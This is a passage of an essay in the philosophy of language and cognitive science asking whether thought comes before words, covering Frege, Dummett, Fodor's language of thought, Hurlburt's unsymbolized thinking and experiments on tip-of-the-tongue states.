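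The principle also has a counterpart for thoughts, which holds that judgements come before concepts. The English edition of Frege's *Begriffsschrift*, the 1879 book that introduced his logical notation, quotes his later remark that he arrived at the parts of a thought by decomposing it. One of the book's examples is "Cato killed Cato", which we can take as a claim about Cato that he killed Cato, that Cato killed him, or that he killed himself. We find the concept of killing oneself by noticing a pattern in the whole sentence, since it isn't one of the pieces used to build the sentence.

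### From explanation to time

A thought-first philosopher could use the principle to argue that the thought comes before the words. Suppose Maya is about to tell her brother that the keys are in the drawer. If "keys" has a meaning only within a proposition, she can't assemble the thought word by word, starting with the meaning of "keys" and adding the meaning of "drawer". She must already grasp the whole proposition, because otherwise the words would have no meanings for her to choose between.

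This argument depends on the translation of Frege's *Satz* as "proposition". Scholars generally take *Satz* to mean a sentence here, so the principle makes words depend on sentences, which are also part of language. To reach a conclusion about thoughts, the thought-first philosopher has to rely on the claim that judgements come before concepts. Stainton's example of the letter gives some support. The man who says "From Spain" conveys a complete proposition without uttering a sentence, so propositions may be fundamental even if sentences are not.

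A worse problem is that the argument infers an order in time from an order of explanation. Nobody can explain what a key is without mentioning locks, but a locksmith can cut a key before building the lock it will open. Explaining what the word "keys" means may likewise require mentioning sentences or propositions, but those include all the ones in which the word could occur, not only the one Maya is about to express. She has used the word for years, so she can begin with "The keys ..." while still trying to remember where they are, and "keys" will have its usual meaning even though she doesn't yet have a complete proposition in mind.

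The argument needs the context principle to be a psychological claim that people can understand a word only as part of a whole sentence. Dummett discusses a weaker version, in which a person may know what a word means outside a sentence but can use that knowledge only when grasping a sentence. Stainton replies that hearers understand remarks like "Nice dress", and that children seem to grasp single words long before they grasp sentences. A defender could say that adults are abbreviating sentences, and that a child's "doggie" is a one-word sentence meaning "There is a dog". Stainton finds such replies implausible. Even if they succeeded, they would show at most that speakers grasp words and propositions together.

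Frege would not have accepted this inference. In the same book, he warns against confusing an account of how an idea arises with a definition, and against confusing the conditions under which we become aware of a proposition with a proof of it. We would need experiments on how speakers plan their sentences to find out when Maya grasps her proposition. Even if she grasps the whole proposition before she speaks, she might grasp it as a silent English sentence, in which case the argument would show that her thought comes before her speech but not that it comes before language.

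### Building sentences out of words

The principle of compositionality, by contrast, seems to put the words before the whole thought. According to this principle, the meaning of a complex expression depends entirely on its structure and the meanings of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives two main reasons for believing it. One is that people understand sentences they have never met, which Davidson's theory of interpretation also had to allow for. The other is that people who understand some sentences tend to understand others made by rearranging the parts. Someone who understands "The dog chased the cat" will also understand "The cat chased the dog". Both facts make sense if people work out the meaning of a sentence from its words and grammar.

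The computer scientist Janssen points out that writers use the name "Frege's principle" for both compositionality and the context principle. The two principles seem incompatible, because it seems circular to say both that a sentence gets its meaning from its words and that a word gets its meaning from sentences.

Dummett's solution was to separate the order in which we recognise meanings from the order in which we explain them. To recognise what a particular sentence means, a hearer must already know its words, so words come first. But to explain what it is for a word to have a meaning, we have to describe what it contributes to sentences, so sentences come first. This is not circular, because the two tasks are different. Similarly, we can add up the values of a handful of coins to get their total value, even though each coin has value only because people accept it in whole transactions.

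Stainton puts the same point as an equation. Under compositionality, we (figuratively) add the meanings of the parts to the structure to get the meaning of the whole. Under the context principle, we start with the whole and subtract the structure and the other parts to find the meaning of the remaining part. A learner need not understand every sentence of a language before understanding any word. If she understands "Maya sleeps", "Maya sings" and "Tom sleeps" from the way people use them, she can work out what each word contributes and then understand "Tom sings" without ever having heard it.

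The meaning of a sentence may not determine what each of its words means. In the Spanish sentence "María no fuma" ("María doesn't smoke"), it is natural to take "no" to mean *doesn't* and "fuma" to mean *smokes*. But the sentence would mean the same if "María no" stood for María and "fuma" meant *doesn't smoke*. Other sentences with these words rule out this second reading, but Quine and Putnam argued that one could rearrange the meanings of words throughout a whole language without changing the meaning of any sentence. If sentences were the only source of word meaning, there might then be no fact about what a single word means. Stainton notes that the way people use words on their own could settle what the sentences leave open.

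Dummett's distinction makes the thought-first argument look even weaker. Hearers usually understand the words first and then the sentence, even though Dummett considers the context principle true. Speakers may well start with something to say and then look for words, but that would be a fact about speaking, which cannot be derived from a principle that applies equally to speakers and hearers.

### Thoughts that nobody thinks

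In his essay "Thought" (1918), Frege put thoughts before language, though not in the sense that the argument about Maya requires. He used "thought" to mean what a complete declarative sentence expresses and what can be true or false, which is close to what philosophers now call a proposition. He did not mean an event in anyone's mind. He contrasted thoughts with "ideas", his term for sensations, moods, mental images and other inner states, each of which belongs to one person. *Demythologizing the Third Realm* (Rousse, 2015) discusses Frege's example of walking past a green field with a companion. Each has a private impression of the green, but they can agree or disagree about whether there is a field in front of them. They could not do so if the thought that a field is there were itself a private impression.

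Thoughts are therefore objective, but they are not located in space and nobody can see or touch them. Frege put them in a "third realm", distinct from the physical world and the inner world of ideas. The thought that Pythagoras' theorem expresses was true before anybody discovered it and would have been true if nobody ever had. A person who thinks it "grasps" it rather than creating it. Frege admitted he could not explain how a mind that exists in time grasps something timeless, and in a draft of 1897 he called this perhaps the most mysterious process of all.

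Frege was much less willing to say that *people* can think without words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* quotes an 1882 essay in which he argued that new sensations soon drive out our fleeting memory images, whereas a symbol gives us something stable that we can produce at will. He compared inventing symbols to discovering how to sail against the wind, because symbols are things we perceive, yet they free our thinking from what we are perceiving at the moment. Michaelson and Textor show in *Tolerating Sense Variation* that he went on to claim that we think in words or mathematical signs, and that with practice we no longer need to say them aloud. The paper compares this to skilled chess players playing a real game without a board by imagining the moves.

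Shortly before his death, Frege combined the two views. He held that no thought is tied to one particular sentence, since different sentences can express it, but that human beings need some sentence to be conscious of a thought. He attributed this need to human nature, not to the nature of thoughts, and saw no contradiction in the idea of beings who grasp the same thoughts without putting them in perceptible form.

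So on Frege's view, the thought that the keys are in the drawer exists independently of language, but Maya cannot consciously think it without a sentence. Only the claim about Maya bears on whether people think before they find words, and Frege gives little support for it. In his 1882 essay, he speculates about attention and memory. This shows how symbols might help a mind hold on to a thought, but not that nothing else could. Images or an inner code might also do this, and adults who have lost their language provide a direct test of Frege's claim.

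Scholars disagree about how literally to take Frege's third realm. Rousse defends a deflationary reading, on which Frege was describing the difference between asserting something, which others can contradict, and venting a feeling, which they cannot, rather than adding strange objects to the universe. On this reading, we grasp thoughts through our capacity to use and understand language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Frege thought language presupposes a power of thinking, which therefore cannot itself be language. Frege's remark about beings who need no sentences favours this interpretation, at least for thinking in general, though Rousse may still be right about human beings.

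### Language first, or thought first after all

Dummett developed Frege's work into a view that puts language first. He regarded it as the fundamental axiom of analytical philosophy that "the only route to the analysis of thought goes through the analysis of language", as Duke quotes him in *Dummett on the Origins of Analytical Philosophy*. One of his reasons was that thoughts must exist outside individual minds, as Frege held, since otherwise people could not share them, but Frege's "third realm" of timeless objects is a myth that explains nothing. Dummett thought a common language was the obvious place for thoughts instead, because it is public and people learn it from one another.

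Dummett also argued against the idea that language is a code for thoughts people already have. If it were, understanding "drawer" would mean associating the word with the concept of a drawer, and we would have to say what it is for a concept to come into someone's mind. An image or another word may come to mind, but we would still have to explain what connects it with the concept. Dummett concluded that we should explain having a concept in terms of the ability to use a word. Duke reports a further reason from logic. To say why one belief follows from another, we have to identify the structure of what a person believes, and we do so by analysing sentences.

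This is a doubtful interpretation of Frege. A review of Dummett's *The Nature and Future of Philosophy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Frege never held that analysing language is the only proper way to analyse thought. Frege saw language as our only mirror of thought, but a distorting one, so he designed his notation to depart from ordinary grammar. Dummett's thesis could be true even if Frege did not hold it. But Dummett's argument against the code picture assumes that to have a concept is to have some item appear in the mind. If having a concept is instead an ability, such as the ability to recognise drawers and reason about them, we can ask whether every such ability involves words. Dummett himself allowed that animals, and people absorbed in driving or paddling a canoe, have "proto-thoughts" without words. He held that proto-thoughts, unlike full thoughts, cannot be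 separated from what the creature is doing at the time.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans reversed Dummett's order of explanation. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he first explained what it is to think about a particular object, then used that account to explain how words refer to objects. Suppose Maya looks at a cup and thinks that it is chipped. On Evans's account, she is thinking about that cup, and not an identical one in the cupboard, because she is receiving information from it and can work out where it is. Her brother understands her remark "That cup is chipped" if he comes to think of the same cup in a suitable way. Evans therefore uses the thought to explain the word "that", and uses only perception and a sense of place to explain the thought. Dummett concluded that, by his own definition, Evans no longer counted as an analytical philosopher.

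Christopher Peacocke, another British philosopher, developed a general theory of this kind in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He specifies a concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. To have the concept *and*, a thinker must find certain steps compelling without needing a further reason for them. Someone who believes that it is raining and believes that the door is open must be ready to judge that it is raining and the door is open, and to infer either part from that judgement. The English word "and" then gets its meaning by expressing this concept. If such accounts succeed, they explain what gives beliefs and intentions their content, which Grice did not. Peacocke also wrote on the priority question for a volume in Dummett's honour, though by then *Good maths, stale grammar*, a review in Times Higher Education (1998), was calling the question an "old chestnut".

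Peacocke's theory keeps something very like the context principle. A thinker has the concept *and* only by being able to judge complete contents that contain it, so the whole still comes before the part. But the whole is something a person judges, and it need not be a sentence. Dummett and Peacocke can therefore agree that wholes come first and still disagree about language.

Dummett could reply that the only clear sign that someone finds the step to "and" compelling is that they accept the corresponding sentences. But *Language and Thought* separates how we find out what people think from the order of explanation, and this reply concerns only the former. Concepts whose possession seems to involve words are a harder test for Peacocke's approach. Evans acknowledged that most people who use a name rely on others who know its bearer, much as people who can't tell elms from oaks rely on experts.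 We have to mention other people's use of a word to explain what such a person is thinking about, but we may not have to mention words at all to explain Maya's thought about the cup in front of her.

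## If we do not think in a public language, what do we think in?

Evans and Peacocke tried to explain what makes Maya's thought about a cup a thought about that cup, but their accounts leave open what form the thought takes in her head. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known answer in *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he argued that people think in an inner code with its own words and sentences. Philosophers often call this code "Mentalese". The idea is medieval, and William of Ockham worked out the first systematic version in about 1323. Fodor connected it with the digital computer.

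### Sentences that nobody hears

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a Mentalese sentence has parts that stand for things, and it is compositional like an English sentence, so its meaning depends on what its parts mean and how they are combined. Maya believes that the keys are in the drawer if a sentence with that meaning occurs in her brain and plays the right role there. Philosophers say that such a sentence is in her "belief box". If the same sentence were in her "desire box", she would want the keys to be in the drawer. The boxes stand for the different effects a sentence can have on what she infers and does, not for places in the brain.

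Such a sentence makes no sound, and Maya cannot find it by introspection. It is presumably a pattern of activity in nerve cells. Rey (1998) points out in *Language of thought* that the code could exist in people who say they don't think in words, and even in chimpanzees.

Fodor wanted to explain how a physical object can reason. Suppose Maya believes the keys are in the drawer or the car, finds they are not in the car, and concludes they are in the drawer. A logician can state a rule for this inference that mentions only the shapes of symbols: given "A or B" and "not B", write "A". A machine can follow the rule without knowing what A and B are about, and it will never derive a false sentence from true ones. If Maya's brain treats its inner sentences this way, ordinary physical causes can produce a train of thought that makes sense.

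On this view, meaning seems to have no effect on behavior. Maya opens the drawer because her belief is about the drawer, yet the mechanism responds only to the form of the symbol. Fodor tried to answer this worry, but many philosophers find his answer unconvincing. Some of them still accept the inner code but say that a symbol's meaning can itself affect how the brain processes it.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different problem. He had heard a programmer say that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program amounted to a sentence with that meaning. Fodor replied that a thought needs an inner sentence only when it takes part in reasoning as a separate step, and that a rule can be built into how a system works. The reply is fair, but it means we can't list someone's inner sentences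 just by listing the beliefs we find it useful to ascribe to them.

### Why suppose that thoughts have parts?

Fodor borrowed one argument from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Maya can think that her brother has the keys, that her brother's neighbour has them, or that her brother's neighbour's dentist has them. She would eventually run out of memory or patience, but no thought in the series seems to be the last she could have. Fodor concluded that thought is *productive*: a finite brain can produce endlessly many thoughts because it builds them from a limited stock of parts, using rules it can apply repeatedly. Critics reply that each person has only a finite number of thoughts, so the unlimited capacity may be an idealisation that needs no explanation.

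Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn offered a second argument in 1988 that avoids this objection. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. Fodor and Pylyshyn named this feature of thought *systematicity*. We should expect it if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, but it would be a strange coincidence if each thought were a single unstructured item, like a sentence that a tourist has memorised from a phrasebook.

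Porot and Mandelbaum (2025) acknowledge in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* that much of the evidence for systematicity comes from what people say and understand, so it does not automatically extend to infants or animals. Systematicity also does not show that we think in Mentalese rather than English. If Maya thought in silent English, her thoughts would be systematic too, because she can rearrange the parts of English sentences.

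Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against psychologists who modelled the mind as a neural network. They accepted that someone could build a network that represents both thoughts about Louise and Abdel. But someone could also build one that represents only the first, so the fact that a mind is a network would not explain why all the minds we know are systematic. Some defenders of networks answered that one pattern of numbers, spread over many units, can encode who called whom even if no separate part of it stands for Louise. Further operations on the pattern can then use that structure. Such a network might itself count as having a language of thought. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a neural system called NEO that learns both the vocabulary and the meanings of an inner code from what it observes. The code has distinct parts that recombine, although the network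 runs it using continuous quantities.

### How could a child learn a first word?

Fodor's argument about language learning gives a better reason to think that the inner code is not English. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he claimed that nobody could learn a spoken language without already having an inner one. He assumed that children learn words by testing hypotheses. A child who hears "cat" when a black cat walks in might guess that the word refers to cats, pets or black things, then drop the guesses that don't fit later examples. She can't frame these guesses in English because she hasn't learned it yet, so she must already have another medium in which she can represent cats.

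Fodor denied that anyone learns Mentalese, so no further medium is needed in which to frame hypotheses about it. He thought that testing hypotheses could never give anyone a new concept. To discover that a made-up word applies to whatever is green or triangular, for example, you must already be able to think *green or triangular*. He called unlearned concepts "innate", and critics found it preposterous that a baby might have an innate concept of a carburettor. But Fodor agreed that people can think about carburettors only after suitable experiences. He denied only that they acquire the concept by a rational process, such as weighing evidence, rather than by one more like catching a cold.

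Most critics reply that people can learn concepts without testing hypotheses. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children build some new concepts out of simpler resources. For example, they may recite "one, two, three" as a meaningless list and only later work out how the order of the words relates to quantities. Fodor objected that they could not work this out without already having the number concepts. Davidson's story about a child who picks up "table" through reward and correction is another alternative, though he could not say how the child gets from associations to judgements.

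Fodor's argument is more convincing for "cat" than for numbers. A child who recognises cats and expects them to run away already has something to attach the word to. But this shows only that some medium comes before English, not that the medium consists of sentences.

### What gives the inner symbols their meaning?

Suppose the English word "cat" has its meaning because speakers connect it with an inner symbol for cats. The inner symbol's meaning then needs explaining too. Laurence and Margolis (1997) present this objection as a dilemma in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*. If the inner symbol gets its meaning from a symbol in a further language, the same question arises about that language, and so on without end. If it gets its meaning in some other way, we could apply that explanation to English and do without the inner language.

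Defenders of Mentalese usually choose the second option. A hearer has to know what an English word refers to, but a person thinks in Mentalese without reading or interpreting it. One inner symbol might stand for cats because cats regularly cause it to occur, and another might mean *or* because of its role in inferences like the one about the keys. This account stops the regress, but critics can still say that the inner language is superfluous.

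Laurence and Margolis answer that explaining the meaning of English words was never the only reason to believe in Mentalese. Its defenders also want to explain how people reason about situations they have never met and how mental processes can operate on parts of a thought. These reasons would remain even if one theory of meaning worked for both English and Mentalese. There is also some reason for a theory of meaning to start with the inner symbols. Whether Maya says "cat" when she sees one depends on whom she is with and what she wants to tell them, but the thought of a cat tends to come to her whether she wants it or not. A theory that explains meaning by regular causes is therefore more likely to work for thoughts than for words.

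The reply defeats the regress objection, but nobody has a satisfactory theory of how the inner symbols get their meaning. Suppose Maya mistakes a small dog for a cat at dusk. If her symbol simply meant whatever causes it, it would mean *cat or small dog at dusk*, and she would not have made a mistake. Fodor and others have proposed more complicated causal theories, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the best of them face serious problems that no one knows how to solve. A thought-first philosopher who wants to use Mentalese to complete Grice's account of meaning faces the same problems.

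### Thinking in maps and images

Some thinking seems to use no sentences, either in English or in Mentalese. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, they take longer the further they would have to turn one to match the other, as if they were rotating an image. Psychologists also broadly agree that rats and other mammals find their way using an inner representation of the layout of their surroundings. A map suits this purpose well because moving one marker changes its distance from everything else, whereas someone using a list of sentences would have to correct each distance separately.

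Maps and images also have parts whose arrangement matters. A map that can show the fork to the left of the spoon can also show the spoon to the left of the fork. So systematicity alone does not show that thought is like a language. The more important difference between language and maps or images concerns logic.

"Not" is hard to express in a picture. A drawing of an empty drawer shows a drawer without keys, but also one without spoons, stamps or mice, and nothing in it singles out the keys. As Porot and Mandelbaum note, a mind could get some of the benefits of "not" by representing absence in this way, but it would not have a symbol that turns any thought into its opposite. "Or" is also hard to picture. Maya can picture the keys in the drawer and picture them in the car, but a single picture with keys in both places represents two sets of keys, and two separate pictures do not indicate that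 one of them is correct. "Some" and "all" are difficult too. A map can show that some drawer is locked only by marking a particular drawer. It can mark every drawer in the flat as locked, but it needs a further convention to indicate that there are no others.

Images are also open to interpretation. Rescorla (2023), in *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, traces some of Fodor's objections to thinking in images to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that a picture of an old man climbing a steep path might look exactly the same if he were sliding down it backwards. Someone could therefore have the picture in mind without believing that the man is climbing.

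A mind could combine maps with logical symbols, so that a thought has the form "[map 1] or [map 2]", but it would then already have part of a language of thought. Fodor allowed that images exist alongside Mentalese, and most cognitive scientists now accept several formats. The thought-first view therefore does not depend on Fodor's hypothesis. A creature with only maps might have thoughts about where things are, even if it could never think that the keys are either in the drawer or in the car.

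### Recent evidence for an inner code

Fodor once presented the language of thought as the only serious theory available. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, make the more modest claim that it explains many findings better than its rivals. They look for six properties: separate parts, parts that stay the same when they change roles, predicates applied to subjects, logical symbols such as "not", automatic use in inference, and abstract content. A format for thought need not have all six, but the paper predicts that the properties tend to occur together, even where public language plays little part.

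Visual memory is one example. After seeing pictures of objects, people may remember whether a book was open or closed but forget its colour, or the reverse. They also sometimes attach a feature of one object to another. These errors would be odd if people stored a picture, since the part of a picture that shows a book's colour also shows its shape. They make sense if memory stores something like a list, whose items can be lost or put in the wrong place. Some of these effects persist when people have to keep repeating words, which makes it hard for them to name what they see. However, the experiments are much more direct evidence that mental representations have separate parts and roles than that they contain logical symbols.

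Porot and Mandelbaum describe experiments in which people judge whether a conclusion is true. Participants take longer to reject a false conclusion if it follows logically from the premises they have just read, even though they need only consider whether it is believable. This happens even when a second task occupies their attention, so they seem to be sensitive to logical form without trying to be. But they read the arguments as sentences, so the effect might come from how they process English.

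A newer version, the *probabilistic* language of thought, combines inner sentences with a theory of learning from uncertain evidence. The learner builds possible rules from a stock of basic symbols and starts by favouring simple ones. Each new example raises the probability of the rules that fit it and lowers that of the others. In one experiment, people had to work out from examples what an invented word such as "wudsy" meant, which might be "the tallest object that is either blue or green". Researchers then compared people's guesses with those of several computer models. Models that only registered similarity to earlier examples matched the guesses poorly. Models that had to build every other logical symbol from a single one did better, and those with "and", "or", "not" and "if" built in did better still. The best models also had symbols for "some" and "all".

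The participants in that experiment could speak, so they may have framed their rules in silent English. A study of geometry is harder to explain this way. French adults, French kindergarten children and Himba adults from southern Africa had to find the odd shape in a group. The Himba participants had no formal schooling and no words for geometric shapes. A model that described each shape as a list of geometric properties matched human performance better than the neural networks the researchers tried. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that other networks might perform as well. Hartshorne agrees that language-like representations are part of the explanation, but argues in a commentary that we cannot understand them apart from other kinds of representation.

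### What does inner speech do?

Even if most thinking takes place in some other code, people do talk to themselves silently, and this may be useful. Carruthers (2002), in *The cognitive functions of language*, argues that people use language for some but not all of their thinking, as well as to communicate. He supposes that the mind has specialised systems, each limited to its own subject matter. One may keep track of the shape of a room and another of the colours of objects. Because people can talk about both, the language system must be able to draw on what each system produces, and it can combine the two in a sentence like "It's left of the blue wall". Saying this sentence silently gives people a thought that neither specialised system could have formed alone.

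Carruthers's account would explain why people whose language system is kept busy do badly at combining a landmark with the geometry of their surroundings. But *Commentary on "The cognitive functions of language" by Peter Carruthers* points out that some concepts belong to no specialised system and must reside somewhere else. If they reside in a central system with its own inner code, that system could do the combining without grammar or sound. Robbins (2002), in *What domain integration could not be*, complains that it isn't clear which kind of thinking Carruthers believes happens in language. People who can still reason after losing their language provide a more direct test.

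Carruthers had also argued, in a 1996 book, that *conscious* thinking uses sentences of natural language. Wittgenstein had rejected one possible objection to this view, that a silent sentence is only a string of sounds until the thinker adds a meaning. In section 329 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he wrote that when he thinks in language, there are no "meanings" going through his mind in addition to the words, and the language is itself the vehicle of thought. A few sections later, he suggested saying a sentence with understanding, then leaving out the words and doing only what accompanied them. He compared this to singing a tune with expression and then trying to repeat the expression without the tune.

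Wittgenstein's remark concerns only one of the five claims behind the slogan "thought needs language", the claim about vehicles, and it applies only when someone thinks in words. It does not rule out thinking without them. In section 330 he imagines a writer who tests the point of a pen, makes a face and carries on with a gesture of resignation. The writer has in effect thought, without words, that the pen is blunt but will do. The remark does not refute Fodor either, because he never supposed that we notice the inner sentences he proposed. It does count against the assumption that a spoken sentence must have a conscious, wordless counterpart.

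### Thoughts without words or images

The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades asking people what is going through their minds. His participants carry a beeper that goes off at random, usually about six times a day, and note what they were experiencing just as the beep began. An interviewer questions them about it within 24 hours. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, describe one participant, Abigail, who was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. The thought was definitely about Julio and those two vehicles, yet she reported no words or images. Hurlburt calls this "unsymbolized thinking".

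In a study of 30 American students, unsymbolized thinking, which is thought without words, images or other symbols, occurred in 22% of the sampled moments. The rate for individual students ranged from zero, for eight of them, to 80%. People who insist that all thinking is in words and people who find this absurd may both be describing their own experience correctly.

Carruthers doubts that such reports describe a conscious thought. He discusses a woman who was looking at a box of cereal when the beeper sounded. She reported wondering, without words, whether to buy it, and thinking that she rarely ate breakfast and might waste it. Anyone who knew her habits could have guessed this, and Carruthers suggests that she was unknowingly guessing too. In other experiments, people choosing among identical items tended to pick one on the right, then said they chose it because it was better quality.

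Hurlburt and Akhter reply that some participants at first believe that what they report is impossible, and that people would hardly invent such an explanation. Inner speech would be easier to report, and Hurlburt finds that beginners often report it by mistake. Fiala and Nichols, in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, add that people typically have little confidence in explanations they have made up, but are confident when they report what they observe in themselves. This is not conclusive, because some of Hurlburt's participants also sound uncertain, though more about how the thought came to them than about what it was. Hurlburt and Akhter admit that an interviewer might lead participants towards the answer, and call for studies by independent researchers.

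Even accurate reports would not show what form these thoughts take in the brain. Hurlburt and Akhter take no position on what underlies the experience. Abigail's brain might have used Mentalese, or English words that never reached her awareness. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, link the phenomenon to inner speech that stops before the words acquire any sound. Hurlburt (2009), in *Unsymbolized Thinking, Sensory Awareness, and Mindreading*, adds that the experience may have sensory aspects, so it need not be purely propositional. The reports are evidence against the claim that people experience all their conscious thoughts as words, but weaker evidence against the claim that the brain uses words to produce those thoughts.

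## Does a word on the tip of the tongue show that the thought came first?

Hurlburt needed a beeper to catch people thinking without words, and critics could doubt his participants' reports. But almost everyone has known what they wanted to say and been unable to find the word. Psychologists call this a tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person can't produce a word but feels sure they know it and expects to recall it at any moment. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* opens with one of its authors on a plane, across the aisle from a famous actor. He could list the actor's films and some of his characters, but took a while to recall the name Duvall. The thought seems to have come before the word, as we would expect on the thought-first view.

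The American psychologist William James described the tip-of-the-tongue state in 1890. He wrote that when we try to recall a forgotten name, the gap in our consciousness is "a gap that is intensely active". We immediately reject a wrong name because it does not fit, and the gap for one name feels different from the gap for another. Empty gaps could not differ like this, so something must already be in mind, which might be a meaning, part of the word's sound, or both.

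### Catching the state in a laboratory

The first real experiment came much later. Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, read out definitions of 49 rare words to 56 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. One of the words was "sextant", defined as a navigational instrument for measuring angles, especially the height of the sun, moon and stars at sea. Students who felt that a word was about to come had to guess its first letter and its number of syllables, and write down any other words that came to mind. Nine students had this feeling about "sextant". They thought of words with a related meaning, such as "astrolabe" and "compass", and of words with a similar sound, such as "secant", "sextet" and "sexton".

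The students reported 360 of these states. In 233 cases they later found the word, or recognised it when the experimenter read it out, so Brown and McNeill could check their guesses. The students guessed the number of syllables correctly 57% of the time. Brown and McNeill give the same figure for the first letter, but their own breakdown adds up to 117 correct guesses out of 233, which is 50%. Either figure is far better than guessing at random among 26 letters. By comparison, the words that students listed as similar only in meaning shared a first letter with the missing word 8% of the time.

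So James's gap seems to be partly filled with information about the word's form, which helps to explain how a wrong candidate can feel wrong. "Astrolabe" has too many syllables. "Sextet" has the right number of syllables and the right first and last letters, but on Brown and McNeill's account a student rejects it because its meaning does not match the definition.

Later psychologists have questioned how much people in this state know. Brown and McNeill had no proper comparison, because they did not ask for guesses about words that students had failed to recall *without* having the feeling. *On the relationship between tip-of-the-tongue states and partial recollective experience* (Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary, 2023) made that comparison using general knowledge questions. According to Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion*, first-letter guesses were right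 about 11% of the time in the state and 8% otherwise, and guesses about syllables were no better in the state. Yet people believed their guess was correct 58% of the time in the state, compared with 7% otherwise.

The feeling can even occur when there is no word to find. Ball (2025), in *Locating tip-of-the-tongue in lexical retrieval*, mentions an experiment in which people reported it after trying to name the currency of a country that does not exist. Some psychologists therefore think that a question that merely seems familiar can trigger the feeling, which then makes people search harder and guess more. The feeling is still some evidence of knowledge, as Scientific American also reports that people pick the right answer from a list more often after such a state (55% against 42%). Brown and McNeill's high scores come only from cases in which the person turned out to be looking for a word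 that could be checked, and those are the cases that matter for an argument about whether the thought came before the word.

### From concept to sound

Most models of speech divide the production of a word into stages. An Italian speaker who wants to ask for a pen begins with the concept of a pen, which is not yet tied to any word. The concept activates a grammatical entry, called a lemma, for a noun in her vocabulary. The lemma records that the noun is feminine, so it goes with "la" and not "il", but does not include the noun's sound. She then retrieves the sound form "penna", with its syllables, stress and individual sounds, and turns it into movements of her mouth.

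Slips of the tongue suggest that choosing a word and finding its sound are separate steps. Saying "shoulders" for "elbows" is an error in choosing the word, while saying "mushroom" for "mustache" is an error in finding the sound. On the standard account, a tip-of-the-tongue state occurs between these two steps, when a speaker has the word's grammatical entry but can't retrieve its full sound form.

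If that is right, people in a tip-of-the-tongue state should know grammatical facts about the word they can't say. Italian is a good language for testing this because the gender of most nouns for things is arbitrary. "Sasso" and "pietra" both mean "stone", but the first is masculine and the second feminine, so speakers can't work out the gender of such nouns from their meaning.

In *Grammatical Gender Is on the Tip of Italian Tongues*, Vigliocco, Antonini and Garrett (1997) gave 60 students in Trieste the definitions of 54 nouns. When students were stuck on a word that they later recognised or found, they had guessed its gender correctly 84% of the time. Students who could report nothing correct about the word's sound or length were still right 80% of the time. Students did just as well on nouns whose endings give no clue to gender, which suggests they weren't just remembering the last vowel,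 which often reveals gender in Italian. When students had been trying to recall a different word from the one the experimenters intended, their guesses were at chance, with 53% correct.

Caramazza and Miozzo (1997), in *The relation between syntactic and phonological knowledge in lexical access*, found something similar with 53 Italian speakers in Padua. For words on the tip of their tongue, they gave the right gender 74% of the time and the right first sound 28% of the time. For words they did not know or were not looking for, the figures were 51% and 10%. But people who knew a word's gender were no more likely to know its first sound. Caramazza and Miozzo concluded that speakers do not have to go through a grammatical entry to reach a word's sound, and proposed a model without that stage.

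Roelofs and two colleagues (1998) defended the extra stage, and Vinson and Vigliocco (1999) also responded to the finding in *Can independence be observed in a dependent system?*. A missing correlation is fairly weak evidence against the stage. If everyone who is truly stuck on a word has already retrieved its grammatical entry, then wrong answers about gender are lapses in reporting what the entry contains, and there is no reason to expect those lapses to go together with failures to recall the first sound. *A Review on Grammatical Gender Agreement in Speech Production* still cites studies on both sides. But both sides agree that speakers retrieve a word's meaning separately from its sound, and that people often know the gender of a word they can't say.

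### Why does the word get stuck?

There are two main explanations for tip-of-the-tongue states. On the *blocking* account, a similar word stops the speaker from finding the right one. Someone trying to recall "obsidian", for example, can't find it because they keep coming up with "oblong". On the *weak transmission* account, the connection between the word's meaning and its sound has become too weak, for example because the speaker hasn't used the word for years. "Oblong" then comes to mind as a result of the failure and doesn't cause it.

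Hints should help decide between them. The psychologist Gregory Jones gave people definitions and a hint, such as "axial" when the answer was "alchemy". More people reported tip-of-the-tongue states after hints that sounded like the answer, which seemed to support blocking. But *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon* (Meyer and Bock, 1992) points out that Jones had not reported how many people found the answer. A hint might produce more of these states by bringing people a little closer to a word they would otherwise have had no idea of. Meyer and Bock ran a similar experiment with 411 students and counted correct answers too. Hints that sounded like the answer produced the most correct answers, ahead of hints with a related meaning. They also traced Jones's result to a few unusually difficult definitions.

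This favours weak transmission, but the dispute continues. Gong, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*, analysed brain scans of 576 adults who had tried to name 50 famous faces. People whose sound-processing areas were better connected had a name on the tip of the tongue more often. Gong and colleagues take this as support for blocking because they assume that better connections mean a richer store of similar words that could interfere. This evidence is indirect, since the study did not observe one word blocking another.

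People may get stuck partly because they learn their own mistakes. Oliver and Humphreys (2019), in *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat*, gave 40 students the same definitions twice, a week apart. When students got stuck on the same word again, some of the same wrong information came back in 26% of cases, compared with 13% when they had said both times that they didn't know the word. Searching for the word may have strengthened a path from the right meaning to the wrong sound. Whichever account is correct, the speaker has usually identified the meaning and has trouble retrieving the sound.

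### Is this a thought without words?

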